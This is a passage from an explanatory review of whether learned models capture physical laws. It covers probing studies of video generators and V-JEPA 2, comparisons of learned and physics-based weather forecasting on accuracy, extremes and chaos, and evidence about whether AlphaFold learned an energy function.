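The general training did help with unfamiliar scenes. When a scene had three objects, the two models trained from scratch merged them into one in the middle, while all six fine-tuned generators kept them apart. Wan also made the lamp in a photograph of a real room swing with the timing the equation predicts. For rods shorter or longer than any in training, Wan's length estimates always fell outside the training range in the right direction, while those of the models trained from scratch did so in only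 14 to 18 of 36 cases. Wan's median error was at most 6.3%. Kang's finding that generators imitate the nearest example may therefore apply less to generators first trained on a broad range of video, at least for modest steps outside the training range.

The two studies are best read as addressing different questions. Ordinary diffusion training can teach a network a law of motion, including a subtle part of it, from clean videos of one system, but released generators do not reliably apply such laws to the range of objects in a school physics lesson.

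Neither study tests whether what a generator learns about one system applies to others, as Newton's laws do. Li and colleagues had to train their generator on the double pendulum and the rocking block before testing it on them, with a small set of extra parameters for each system. A useful experiment would fine-tune a generator on pendulums alone, then run the other seven *Principia* tests, using two seconds of real footage to show the state of each system. If its scores on falling and sliding did not improve, the generator would have learned how pendulums move without learning how gravity works in general.

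### What the networks represent inside

A generator might represent physics internally and still produce bad videos. Esmati and colleagues looked for such representations in three generators, the smallest of which was a version of Wan with 1.3 billion parameters. They took possible and impossible clips from two benchmarks and ran each generator backwards from the clean video towards noise. They then trained linear probes on the generator's internal activity to tell the two kinds of clip apart.

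The best generator, the small Wan model, averaged 81.27%. Probes on the autoencoder's compressed video did no better than guessing, so the information became readable only inside the generator. In simulated videos of thrown balls, probes also recovered each ball's starting position almost perfectly, and its starting speed with an R² between 0.88 and 0.99.

Esmati and colleagues present this as a sign that generators represent more physics than their videos show. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly, because it applied the probes to benchmark clips rather than to the generators' own failures. To show that a generator represents a rule and breaks it anyway, researchers would need to find the signal for "impossible" inside the network while it makes an impossible video.

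As in the Othello work, another question is whether the network uses what the probe finds. Esmati and colleagues disturbed each layer in turn and measured how much less plausible the resulting video became. The largest effects often came from early layers, whereas the probes worked best on middle or later ones. They measured plausibility with their own probes, so this is only partial evidence about what viewers would see.

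*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) examined how such information is organised in V-JEPA 2, Meta's video version of the joint-embedding predictive architecture. V-JEPA 2 predicts abstract summaries of missing parts of a video. The study used clips from IntPhys, a set of simple animations in which an object may vanish or a cube may turn into a cone.

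Linear probes on the early layers of V-JEPA 2 could not separate possible events from impossible ones. About a third of the way through the network, their accuracy jumped from around 50% to 85–95%. It peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output. The jump came at about the same relative depth in all three sizes of the model. Objects' direction of motion also became readable there, although their speed was readable from the start.

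A physics engine, the software that moves objects in a game, stores each object's velocity and uses that value to compute both its path and its collisions. Joseph and colleagues found no such arrangement in the network they studied. Its signals for direction and for possible events were almost completely unrelated, even though they appeared at the same depth. Direction was spread over dozens of dimensions of the network's activity, so changing it required many coordinated adjustments. Acceleration could be read from that activity without any sign that the network had computed velocity first.

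Newton's mechanics uses the same few quantities, such as mass and velocity, for every problem, whereas V-JEPA 2 seems to have developed separate representations for separate tasks. Such a network may predict well, but a scientist would find it harder to work out a new law from it.

### Impossible events in more realistic scenes

The IntPhys clips are simple, and V-JEPA 2's predecessor, V-JEPA, had almost solved them. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) measured the network's prediction errors, expecting impossible events to produce larger ones. Every version of V-JEPA did better than chance, including one trained on just a week of video. Networks that predicted pixels did about as well as guessing, which appeared to support LeCun's case for predicting summaries.

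*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder with realistic lighting, cluttered backgrounds and a moving camera. Each scene has four videos, two possible and two impossible. For example, a ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick. The same movement is possible in one case and impossible in the other, so a model can't succeed by learning that certain movements look odd.

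| Model | Original IntPhys (%) | IntPhys 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Cosmos | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| VideoMAE v2 | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| People | not tested | 96.4 |

Guessing would give 50%. The figures are best-case results for most of the models, since Bordes and colleagues ran those models about a dozen times with different settings and kept the best result. Cosmos's result on the original test also weakens the argument for V-JEPA's approach, because Cosmos did almost as well as V-JEPA 2 by predicting video compressed by an ordinary autoencoder.

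*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?* (November 2026) found that probing V-JEPA 2's internal representations worked little better than measuring its prediction errors. Linear probes on the largest version of the model distinguished possible from impossible IntPhys 2 events about 58% of the time. The same kind of probe identified which of four appearances a video had about 98% of the time. The high accuracy that Joseph and colleagues reported therefore doesn't carry over to realistic scenes, even with a probe trained for the task.

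The low scores on IntPhys 2 may be partly due to limited memory. In every scene, an obstacle or a turn of the camera hides something from view, often for longer than in earlier tests. V-JEPA 2 and similar networks process a short window of frames at a time. If the frames showing an object have left the window by the time it should reappear, the network has nothing to compare the new frames with. It could therefore represent the rule that objects persist and still fail because it no longer has a record of where the object was.

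## Weather forecasting: learned models against the physical equations

In weather forecasting, unlike in the orbit and video studies, a learned model and a mature scientific model forecast the same events every day, and anyone can check both against the same measurements afterwards. There is also more room to improve on the science. Physicists have known the equations of moving air since the nineteenth century, but nobody can solve them exactly for the whole planet or measure the whole atmosphere at once, so physical forecasts contain errors that another method might avoid.

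### How a physical model makes a forecast

A numerical weather model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and stores the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity of each cell. It calculates how these numbers will change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the day of interest. For the wind, the main equation is Newton's second law for a kilogram of air:

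du/dt = −(1/ρ)∇p − 2Ω × u + g + F.

Here u is the air's velocity, ρ its density, ∇p the change in pressure with distance, Ω the Earth's rotation, g gravity and F friction. The pressure term pushes air towards low pressure and the rotation term deflects it sideways, so winds outside the tropics circle a low instead of blowing straight into its centre. Other equations express the conservation of mass, energy and water.

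The best-known physical model is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its grid cells are about 9 kilometres wide, too wide to represent an individual thunderstorm, so it estimates the effects of clouds with adjustable approximations.

Every forecast also needs a starting state, which ECMWF gets by data assimilation. Software takes a short forecast made a few hours earlier as a first guess and corrects it with the latest readings from satellites, aircraft and weather stations. Suppose the first guess for a town is 10 degrees with a typical error of 2, and a thermometer reads 13 degrees with a typical error of 1. Weighting each value by one over its squared error gives

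(10/4 + 13/1) / (1/4 + 1) = 12.4 degrees.

The real calculation adjusts millions of numbers together. Because the physical model links them, a pressure reading in one place also corrects the estimate of the wind around it. Meteorologists call the result an analysis.

In the studies below, HRES is ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, run from the best estimate of the atmosphere's initial state. ECMWF also runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states, and the spread between them indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

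### How a learned model makes one

A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network trained on past weather. The training data usually come from a reanalysis, which ECMWF produces by applying one fixed version of its assimilation software to decades of observations. The most widely used reanalysis, ERA5, contains hourly estimates of the global atmosphere since 1940.

GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours earlier. Forty such steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes less than a minute on a single chip. Google DeepMind trained it on 39 years of ERA5 to reduce its squared error, and it beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and forecast length. GenCast, which followed in 2024, uses diffusion, the method behind video generators, to produce many possible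 forecasts instead of one. It beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97% of 1,320 such combinations.

ECMWF runs a learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside the IFS. The single-forecast version became operational in February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), and ECMWF added an ensemble of 51 forecasts that July (ECMWF, 2025). Version 2 of both went live on 12 May 2026. Google released its latest system, WeatherNext 3, in September 2026. The AIFS ensemble and WeatherNext both produce varied forecasts partly by feeding random noise into the network, and their developers trained them with a probabilistic score instead of squared error.

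Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that the US weather agency's learned model uses 0.3% of the computing resources its physical model needs for a 16-day forecast. That figure excludes the computing used to train the learned model.

### Two scores, and why one of them rewards blur

The usual score for a single forecast is the root-mean-square error,

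RMSE = √(Σ w(f − y)² / Σ w),

where f is the forecast for a grid cell, y the actual value and w a weight for the cell's area.

A forecast can achieve a lower RMSE by hedging between possible outcomes. Suppose a storm will bring winds of 20 metres per second to one of two towns and leave the other calm, and each town is equally likely to be hit. A forecast that picks one town is either perfect or wrong by 20 in both places, so over many such storms its RMSE is 14.1. Forecasting 10 for both towns gives an RMSE of 10, though it describes weather that can't happen. Early learned models trained on squared error therefore produced smooth maps with weak storms. *AIFS* (2024), the first paper on ECMWF's system, reported that the system's forecasts varied somewhat less than those of the IFS.

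For ensembles, researchers use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) described earlier, which they can calculate directly from the members. If the members are x₁, x₂ and so on, and y is the outcome, then

CRPS = average of |xᵢ − y| − ½ × average of |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

where the second average covers all pairs, including each member paired with itself. The first term penalises distance from the outcome. The second gives some credit for spread. For members of 20, 22 and 24 degrees and an outcome of 25, the terms are 3 and 0.89, so the score is 2.11.

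| Forecast (degrees) | CRPS if the outcome is 22 | CRPS if the outcome is 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 only | 0 | 3.00 |
| 21, 22, 23 | 0.22 | 2.56 |
| 20, 22, 24 | 0.44 | 2.11 |

Lower scores are better. The widest ensemble scores slightly worse than narrower ones when the central forecast is right, but better by a larger margin when it is wrong. Training on this score does not push a network to merge two possible storms into a weak one, because the network can put a storm in different places in different ensemble members.

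### The latest results

The learned ensembles now beat ECMWF's physical ensemble on most measures. In ECMWF's comparison, the first AIFS ensemble improved forecasts by up to 25% and did better for most of the atmosphere, but worse for temperatures at a pressure of 100 hectopascals, about 16 kilometres up. It also gave better temperature forecasts at weather stations for every forecast length, and better rainfall forecasts for the first half of the forecast period. Version 2 has since improved a lot at high altitude. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the single-forecast version gained three days of skill there, and that its wave-height errors were about 10% lower than those of the IFS when both were compared with satellite measurements.

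Wind near the ground is an exception. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared the two ECMWF ensembles at weather stations from July to November 2025, and the physical ensemble's wind forecasts were clearly better before any statistical correction.

WeatherNext 3 is probably the most accurate global system at present. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) compared it with version 2 of the AIFS ensemble on live data from 1 July to 11 August 2026. Its error (CRPS) for the upper atmosphere was about 10% lower in forecasts up to a week ahead. The test was short, and WeatherNext's developers ran it themselves. Over all of 2024, a version from an earlier training run improved on WeatherNext 2 by about 5% for the upper atmosphere. This means it can forecast about six hours further ahead with the same accuracy. That gain came a little over a year after the previous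 version, while physical forecasting has gained about a day per decade.

WeatherNext 3's short-range temperature forecasts had a CRPS up to 40% lower than the physical ensemble's at stations that had supplied no training data. Rasp and colleagues had trained part of the network on readings from other stations, so some of this advantage came from learning how temperatures at a thermometer differ from the average over a grid cell. The physical forecasts had only a simple correction for altitude.

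Learned models have also done well at predicting where hurricanes will go. *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025) gives preliminary figures for 13 Atlantic storms. Google's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main US physical model. The analysis left out ECMWF's model, which is usually much stronger than the US one.

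### Record heat, and how to score it

A model's average score is a poor guide to how well it forecasts the days that matter most. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested GraphCast and two other learned models, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, on cases in which a place broke its 1979–2017 record for the month. In 2020 there were 162,751 such cases for heat, counting each grid cell and time separately. GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature better than HRES overall, but HRES was better on records for heat, cold and wind at nearly every forecast length. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as though their forecasts were capped near the old record.

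Wessel, Spuler and colleagues objected in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (October 2026) that this comparison was unfair. A network trained on squared error estimates the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES calculates one physically possible outcome. The average will be too mild whenever something extreme happens, even if the network has used all the available information.

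To see how large this effect can be, suppose that actual departures from normal temperature and those forecast by a physical model both follow bell curves with a spread of 5 degrees, and that the two have a correlation of 0.9. Multiplying every forecast departure by 0.9 then gives the lowest squared error.

| | Physical forecast | The same forecast × 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE over all days | 2.24 | 2.18 |
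| Average forecast when the actual departure is 10 degrees | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| RMSE on those days | 2.40 | 2.73 |

The second forecast contains exactly the same information as the first, but it is more accurate on average and less accurate on extremes. Its shortfall also grows in proportion to the heat, so the pattern Zhang and colleagues found is weak evidence of a cap.

They also ran a more convincing test, in which they shifted every forecast up or down by a multiple of its usual variation and checked how well it identified records at each setting. This should offset much of any uniform tendency to forecast too mildly, but HRES still did better than GraphCast. The early learned models may therefore really have been worse at identifying records, although the comparison is less certain because HRES and GraphCast were scored against different analyses.

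Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles only with other ensembles. They used land temperatures in 2022 and included a physical ensemble with a standard statistical correction. For each grid cell, the correction replaces the ensemble's average m with a + bm plus a seasonal term, and its variance s² with γ + δs², using constants fitted to earlier forecasts. The first two columns of results are for forecasts three days ahead. The Brier score is the squared-distance penalty for probabilities described earlier.

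| Ensemble | Improvement in CRPS, all temperatures | Improvement in Brier score, heat records | Heat records above every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | – | – | 39–45% |
| Physical, corrected | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |

When the temperature in London broke the record on 19 July 2022, every forecast in the physical ensemble was too cool, even 12 hours ahead. But GenCast gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the actual value.

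The learned models' probabilities were also well calibrated. Records occurred about 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted, and 1.48 times as often as the physical ensemble predicted.

Correcting the physical ensemble with a few constants per grid cell removed more than half of WeatherNext 2's overall advantage and achieved nearly all of the same reduction in missed records. Much of a learned model's improvement near the ground may therefore come from correcting for local biases rather than from a better account of how air moves. The correction did not close the gap on the Brier score for records, so local biases can't be the whole explanation.

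The results also depended on which dataset was treated as the truth. ERA5 contained 622,799 record cases in 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The table uses the operational analysis, on which the developers had fine-tuned both learned models. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 instead, the physical ensemble did better on records at midnight GMT. When they used observations from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models did better again, but by a smaller margin. WeatherNext 2's advantage on records was 10% or 19%, depending on the time of day, and GenCast's was 7% or 16%.

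The evidence now favours the learned ensembles for record heat, at least in the one year tested. It is still unclear whether learned or physical ensembles better forecast extreme wind and rain. ECMWF has also increased the resolution of its physical ensemble since 2022.

### Storms and climates missing from the training data

Forecasting a local record is a mild test of how a model handles conditions outside its training data. London first reached 40°C in 2022, but such heat was already ordinary in Seville, and a network that uses the same weights for every location can apply what it learned in one place to another. A stricter test removes a whole class of events from the training data.

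In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested whether FourCastNet, a learned model from Nvidia, could forecast tropical cyclones stronger than any in its training data. They trained one version on all the data from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same data without cyclones of Category 3 or above. The two were about equally accurate on ordinary weather. But the version trained without the stronger cyclones could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, because it had not learned from weak cyclones how a strong one develops.

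In other versions, the researchers removed strong storms from the training data for only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific. These versions had some skill in forecasting Category 5 storms in the ocean where their training data had none. So the network could apply what it had learned about strong storms in one ocean to another, but could not extrapolate from weaker storms to strong ones. A physical model can do both because its equations are the same for every storm, although its grid may be too coarse to reproduce a storm's full strength. FourCastNet is an old model, and whether the result holds for WeatherNext 3 is unknown until someone repeats the experiment.

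In 2024, Thomas Rackow and colleagues tested a different change by starting three learned models from simulated weather in a pre-industrial climate and in one 2.9 degrees warmer than today's. The models still made skilful forecasts, which suggests that they had learned relationships that hold beyond the present climate. However, two of them drifted towards present-day temperatures, cooling the warmer climate. This drift may do little harm to a forecast of a few days, but it would ruin a climate projection over decades.

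Adding physical equations to a learned model doesn't guarantee that it will work in a different climate. NeuralGCM, a hybrid model that Google researchers published in 2024, calculates large-scale winds from physics and uses neural networks for processes such as clouds. Its developers reported that it, too, did not extrapolate to substantially different climates.

### Do the learned models follow atmospheric dynamics?

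In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) tested Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei. They held its atmosphere at average seasonal conditions, then made one local change and watched what followed. None of the four experiments resembled the training data.

In the first, they added a steady source of heat in the tropics. Nearby winds formed the pattern that theory predicts, and large waves spread towards higher latitudes. In the second, a small disturbance in the North Pacific jet stream grew into a realistic storm with fronts. In the third, they changed the pressure pattern without changing the wind, and within about six hours the two came back into balance, as the rotation term in the equation above requires.

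In the last experiment, a patch of low pressure over the subtropical Atlantic developed into a hurricane if it was deeper than about 5 hectopascals. With all the moisture removed from the air, no hurricane formed. This is physically right, because hurricanes get their energy from condensing water vapour. A network that merely continued familiar storm tracks would probably still have produced one.

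Hakim and Masanam concluded that Pangu-Weather encodes realistic physics in these cases. They did not run the same experiments on a physical model, so their results show that the responses have the right form, but not that they are the right size. ECMWF has since stopped running Pangu-Weather, and repeating the tests on a current system would be more useful.

Massimo Bonavita of ECMWF examined Pangu-Weather's ordinary forecasts in 2024 and was less favourable. He found that they lacked small-scale detail and were less physically consistent than a physical model's forecasts, and he attributed part of their accuracy to the missing detail. The two studies are compatible, since a model can respond correctly to a large disturbance and still blur the fine structure of the wind.

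AIFS is a more recent example. In its earlier version, vertical winds near the top of the atmosphere were too strong, and the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, did not form properly. Version 2 gets the circulation right, but Clare and colleagues note that this did not translate directly into better forecast scores. The older model could evidently forecast well with a major part of the circulation wrong, so scores alone would not have revealed the fault.

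ECMWF now also restricts AIFS's outputs to physically possible values, so that rainfall can't be negative, for example. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* reports that such constraints substantially improved its rain forecasts.

### The limit set by chaos

No forecaster, learned or physical, can predict daily weather indefinitely. Small errors in the starting state grow until the forecast is no better than a guess based on the season. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that more precise measurements can extend a forecast only up to a limit, because errors at smaller scales grow faster. If all errors doubled in the same fixed time, each halving of the starting error would extend the forecast by the same amount, and there would be no limit. But if the first halving gains one day, the second half a day, the third a quarter, and so on, even endless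 halving gains no more than two days in total. Estimates of the limit for mid-latitude weather are usually around two weeks.

A good model of the atmosphere should reproduce this behaviour. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig ran Pangu-Weather from starting states that differed by much less than today's measurement errors. In physical models, such tiny differences grow very quickly at first, largely through thunderstorms. Pangu-Weather did not reproduce this rapid growth, so someone relying on it would wrongly conclude that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. When the starting differences were as large as today's measurement errors, they grew about as fast as in physical models.

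This failure makes sense given the training, because the data contain neither thunderstorms in full detail nor pairs of almost identical starting states, and minimizing squared error discourages small, unpredictable features. The failure doesn't harm ordinary forecasts, since real errors in the starting state are never that small, but it would seriously mislead a scientist who used the model to study predictability.

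In 2025, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted GraphCast's starting states, using the weather that actually followed, to make its forecasts as accurate as possible. Errors at ten days fell by 86%, and some skill lasted beyond 30 days, which they took as a challenge to the two-week limit on weather prediction. But when they gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, the largest reduction in error was only 21%, at four days. Much of the adjustment therefore probably compensated for GraphCast's own faults. If GraphCast also fails to reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors, its long forecasts are not evidence of how predictable the real atmosphere is.

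ECMWF's ensemble avoids part of the problem by borrowing from the physical system. According to *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026), AIFS members start from the altered analyses made for the IFS, which include disturbances calculated to grow quickly. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) reports that ECMWF has also begun experimental learned forecasts up to six weeks ahead. These don't contradict the limit, because forecasts at that range generally predict broad tendencies, such as whether a week will be warmer than usual.

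### How much of the skill comes from the physical model

A network trained on a physical model's output can beat that model. Its targets are analyses, which are model output corrected with observations, so it learns to predict what the weather did next rather than what the physical model had predicted. It can therefore learn to avoid the physical model's forecasting errors, but it inherits any errors that remain in the analyses.

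Learned models depend heavily on the physical model. ECMWF says it trained version 2 of the AIFS ensemble only on ERA5 and its own operational analyses, not directly on observations, and every forecast starts from an IFS analysis. Jacobs reports that Daryl Kleist, an official at the US weather agency, said much of the gain in skill of the agency's learned models comes from training on such data.

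A software update in 2026 showed how much a learned model can depend on the particular analyses it was trained on. ECMWF's upgrade to the IFS substantially changed its analyses, which are estimates of the state of the atmosphere. When the older AIFS started from the new analyses, its errors in surface temperature rose by up to 20%. Clare and colleagues report that further training on the new analyses removed most of the added error, although a small amount remained in the Arctic.

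Several groups are trying to forecast the weather without a physical model. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) presents ObsCast, a regional system from Microsoft. One network learns to turn satellite, radar and station readings into a complete map of conditions near the ground, and a second learns to forecast those maps up to 18 hours ahead. Neither network receives any data from a physical model.

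Over the United States, ObsCast beat the main US short-range physical model on most near-surface measures, including at stations held out of training. It lost its lead in temperature after about 14 hours, and its lead in rainfall shrank after four to eight hours. Its errors were also larger along the northern border, where weather arrives from Canada, which is outside its forecast area. Zhao and colleagues attribute these weaknesses to missing information about the surrounding region and the upper air.

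The global problem is harder because large parts of the planet have few instruments. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) lists sparse coverage and the difficulty of capturing the full state as major obstacles, and Zhao and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that global systems of this kind were still significantly behind physical ones. ECMWF nevertheless runs a prototype every day, using a network trained only on observations. According to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026), the network processes the latest 30 hours of readings in six-hour windows to build a starting state, then forecasts from there.

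WeatherNext 3 still relied on a physical model in places with few weather stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. The part of it that learned from stations had strong biases there. Rasp and colleagues reduced these biases by adding 2,000 artificial stations per hour, with values taken from ERA5 and ECMWF's analyses, which use a physical model to estimate the weather where nobody has measured it.

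ObsCast learned enough from raw measurements to make good forecasts for several hours ahead, which makes it hard to argue that learned forecasting only copies a physical model. For global forecasts of a week or more, no observation-only system has yet been shown to match systems that combine learning and physics.

### In what sense the learned models are better

Learned weather models are better in the second of the three senses, greater accuracy. The best of them forecast most variables more accurately than the best physical model at most lead times from one day to two weeks, and measurements from weather stations confirm this for temperature. They also need only a small fraction of the computing power to run.

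Learned weather models do not yet cover a broader range of conditions than physical models. A physical model can simulate a much warmer climate or a storm stronger than any on record, and meteorologists can trace its errors to particular approximations. Tests on changed climates and on cyclones missing from the training data suggest that learned models are less dependable in such conditions, though most of those tests used systems that are several years old.

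The evidence that learned weather models capture physical mechanisms is mixed. Pangu-Weather reproduced several large-scale processes under conditions absent from its training data, far more than the orbit transformer achieved, but it got the growth of tiny errors wrong. AIFS forecast well for a year with a faulty Hadley circulation. Meteorologists needed the physical theory to recognise both failures.

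## Protein structure and binding: pattern or physics

When learned models appeared, physical methods were already good at predicting weather but much weaker at predicting protein shapes. Physicists knew the laws that govern how a protein folds, but calculations based on those laws rarely gave its shape accurately. AlphaFold, a learned system from Google DeepMind, now predicts the shapes of most single proteins about as accurately as experiments can measure them. Researchers disagree about whether it has learned some of the physics or only patterns in known proteins. The answer matters most for new drugs and altered proteins, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

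### Folding as a search for the lowest free energy

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, of 20 common types. Most chains fold into one shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* gives the example of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. Its shape creates a pocket that holds an iron-containing molecule, and the iron binds the oxygen. Many drugs work by fitting into pockets like this one.

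In 1961 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues reported that an enzyme they had unfolded could fold up again by itself, which suggested that the sequence of residues determines the shape. The usual explanation is that the chain settles into the shape with the lowest free energy,

G = H − TS.

Here H is the enthalpy, which falls when atoms attract one another; T is the temperature; and S is the entropy, which rises with the number of possible arrangements of the chain and the surrounding water. If two shapes differ in free energy by ΔG, the lower one is e^(ΔG/RT) times as common, where R is the gas constant. At body temperature, a difference of 1.4 kilocalories per mole makes one shape about ten times as common as the other. Most folded proteins are only 5 to 15 kilocalories per mole more stable than the unfolded chain, so a small error in the calculation can make the wrong shape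 appear more stable.

*State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (Roney and Ovchinnikov, 2022) describes two obstacles to finding a protein's shape with an energy function. It is hard to write a function that is both accurate and quick to compute, and even a perfect one would leave far too many shapes to check. If each residue in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes.

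Molecular dynamics simulation avoids checking every possible shape by following the chain as it moves. Software calculates the force on every atom, works out where the atoms will be about two millionths of a nanosecond later, and repeats. Simulating one millisecond of folding takes about 500 billion steps. In 2011 Kresten Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues used a purpose-built supercomputer to simulate 12 small proteins, which folded into shapes close to the measured ones. Physical simulation can find a protein's shape, but most proteins are larger and slower to fold than these 12.

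### How AlphaFold uses evolution

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind announced in 2020, relies on evidence from evolution to predict a protein's structure. It searches databases for similar proteins in other organisms and lines up their sequences, residue by residue, in a multiple sequence alignment. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation that makes one bulkier may make the protein work badly until another mutation makes its neighbour smaller. Two positions that tend to change together across many species are therefore probably close together in space.

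The network combines such clues into a three-dimensional structure. It learned to do this from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures. The exact training set is not public, but OpenFold, an open reproduction with similar accuracy, trained on more than 130,000 protein chains.

### From CASP14 to CASP17

Every two years since 1994, researchers in a competition called CASP have tried to predict protein structures that experimenters have measured or are about to measure but have not published. Its main score for single proteins, GDT_TS, averages the percentages of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom.

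AlphaFold 2 entered CASP14 in 2020. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best predictions that year had a median score above 90 out of 100, and that many matched the measured structure to within experimental error. Scores rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all at CASP16 in 2024, probably because there was little left to gain. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that competitors found the right overall fold for every target. Most of the weaker predictions were for proteins of 500 residues or more.

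The other CASP16 results were weaker. Predictions for complexes of several proteins had improved greatly in 2022 but still fell short of experiment, especially for antibodies attached to their targets, where there is no shared evolutionary record to use. For RNA, learned methods were no better than older ones, and both did badly unless a related structure was known. The same physical forces act in RNA as in proteins, but the archive has far fewer RNA structures to learn from.

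CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026) describes these results as a plateau and concentrates on the weak areas. The first rankings appeared at the end of November 2026. The Chinese news agency Xinhua (2026) reported that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs and selects the best result. Rankings don't measure whether the predictions came closer to experimental results, so we can't tell from them whether the plateau is over.

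### Evidence for a learned energy function

AlphaFold 2 usually fails without its alignment, which suggests that it depends on evolutionary patterns. Roney and Ovchinnikov proposed instead that the network may have learned an approximate energy function and may need the alignment only to find the right region to search. It could then improve the shape by lowering its energy.

Roney and Ovchinnikov tested this by removing the alignment and supplying candidate shapes, so that the network did not have to search for them. AlphaFold accepts known structures of related proteins, called templates, as hints. They gave it a protein's sequence and, as the template, a decoy, a candidate shape that may be right or wrong. They hid the decoy's sequence and most of its side chains (the parts that distinguish one type of residue from another), so that only the general shape remained. If the network can evaluate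 whether a sequence suits a shape, its confidence score should be higher when the decoy is nearly right.

The test covered 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each. Each decoy's score was the product of AlphaFold's two confidence scores and the similarity between the decoy and the structure that AlphaFold returned. The decoys were ranked by this score, and the ranking was compared with their true accuracy. TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1, measured both similarity and accuracy.

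| Method | Average rank correlation with true accuracy | Average TM-score of the top-ranked decoy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, without an alignment | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| DeepAccNet, a network trained to judge structures | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta, a hand-designed energy function | 0.760 | 0.901 |

AlphaFold's own predictions, made without an alignment or a template, had an average TM-score of only 0.408. It was much better at recognising good structures for these proteins than at finding them.

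AlphaFold had probably trained on many of the 133 proteins, so it could have memorized their structures. Roney and Ovchinnikov repeated the test on CASP14 proteins, and AlphaFold again ranked the decoys better than every method entered in the competition. Simple recall is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

The results support the idea that AlphaFold learned a score for how well a sequence fits a shape, but they don't show that the score is a physical energy. Roney and Ovchinnikov say they do not mean a literal free energy. A network could rank decoys well by learning which residues usually lie inside a protein and which ones usually touch. Physics produces those regularities, so the two accounts predict much the same thing for ordinary proteins, but they differ when conditions such as temperature change. Free energy depends on temperature, and most proteins unfold when heated, but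 AlphaFold has no temperature input.

Some newer networks predict structures without an alignment. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model that reached an average TM-score of 0.840 on 334 proteins, using a single sequence for each. A few of its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that relate one position to another, track which residues touch. Some of these same heads matched repeated words in the original language model. This is a clue to how the network finds contacts, but it doesn't settle whether the network has learned an energy, because contacts matter either way.

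### Proteins with two folds

Some proteins switch between two stable folds, often when they bind to another molecule. A network with an accurate energy function should find both folds and identify which one has the lower energy.

Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested AlphaFold 2 and 3 on 92 fold-switching proteins. They used several methods designed to produce more varied predictions, including altering the sequence alignment or dividing it into groups of similar sequences. More than 280,000 predictions yielded both folds for only 32 of the 92 proteins (35%), although both folds of every protein were probably in AlphaFold 2's training data. AlphaFold 3 by itself predicted both folds for seven proteins.

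The confidence scores were misleading too. About 30% of all predictions from the most successful method matched neither known fold, compared with nearly 70% of its top-ranked predictions. AlphaFold 2 also predicted the lower-energy fold more accurately and confidently than the higher-energy one only half the time, no better than chance.

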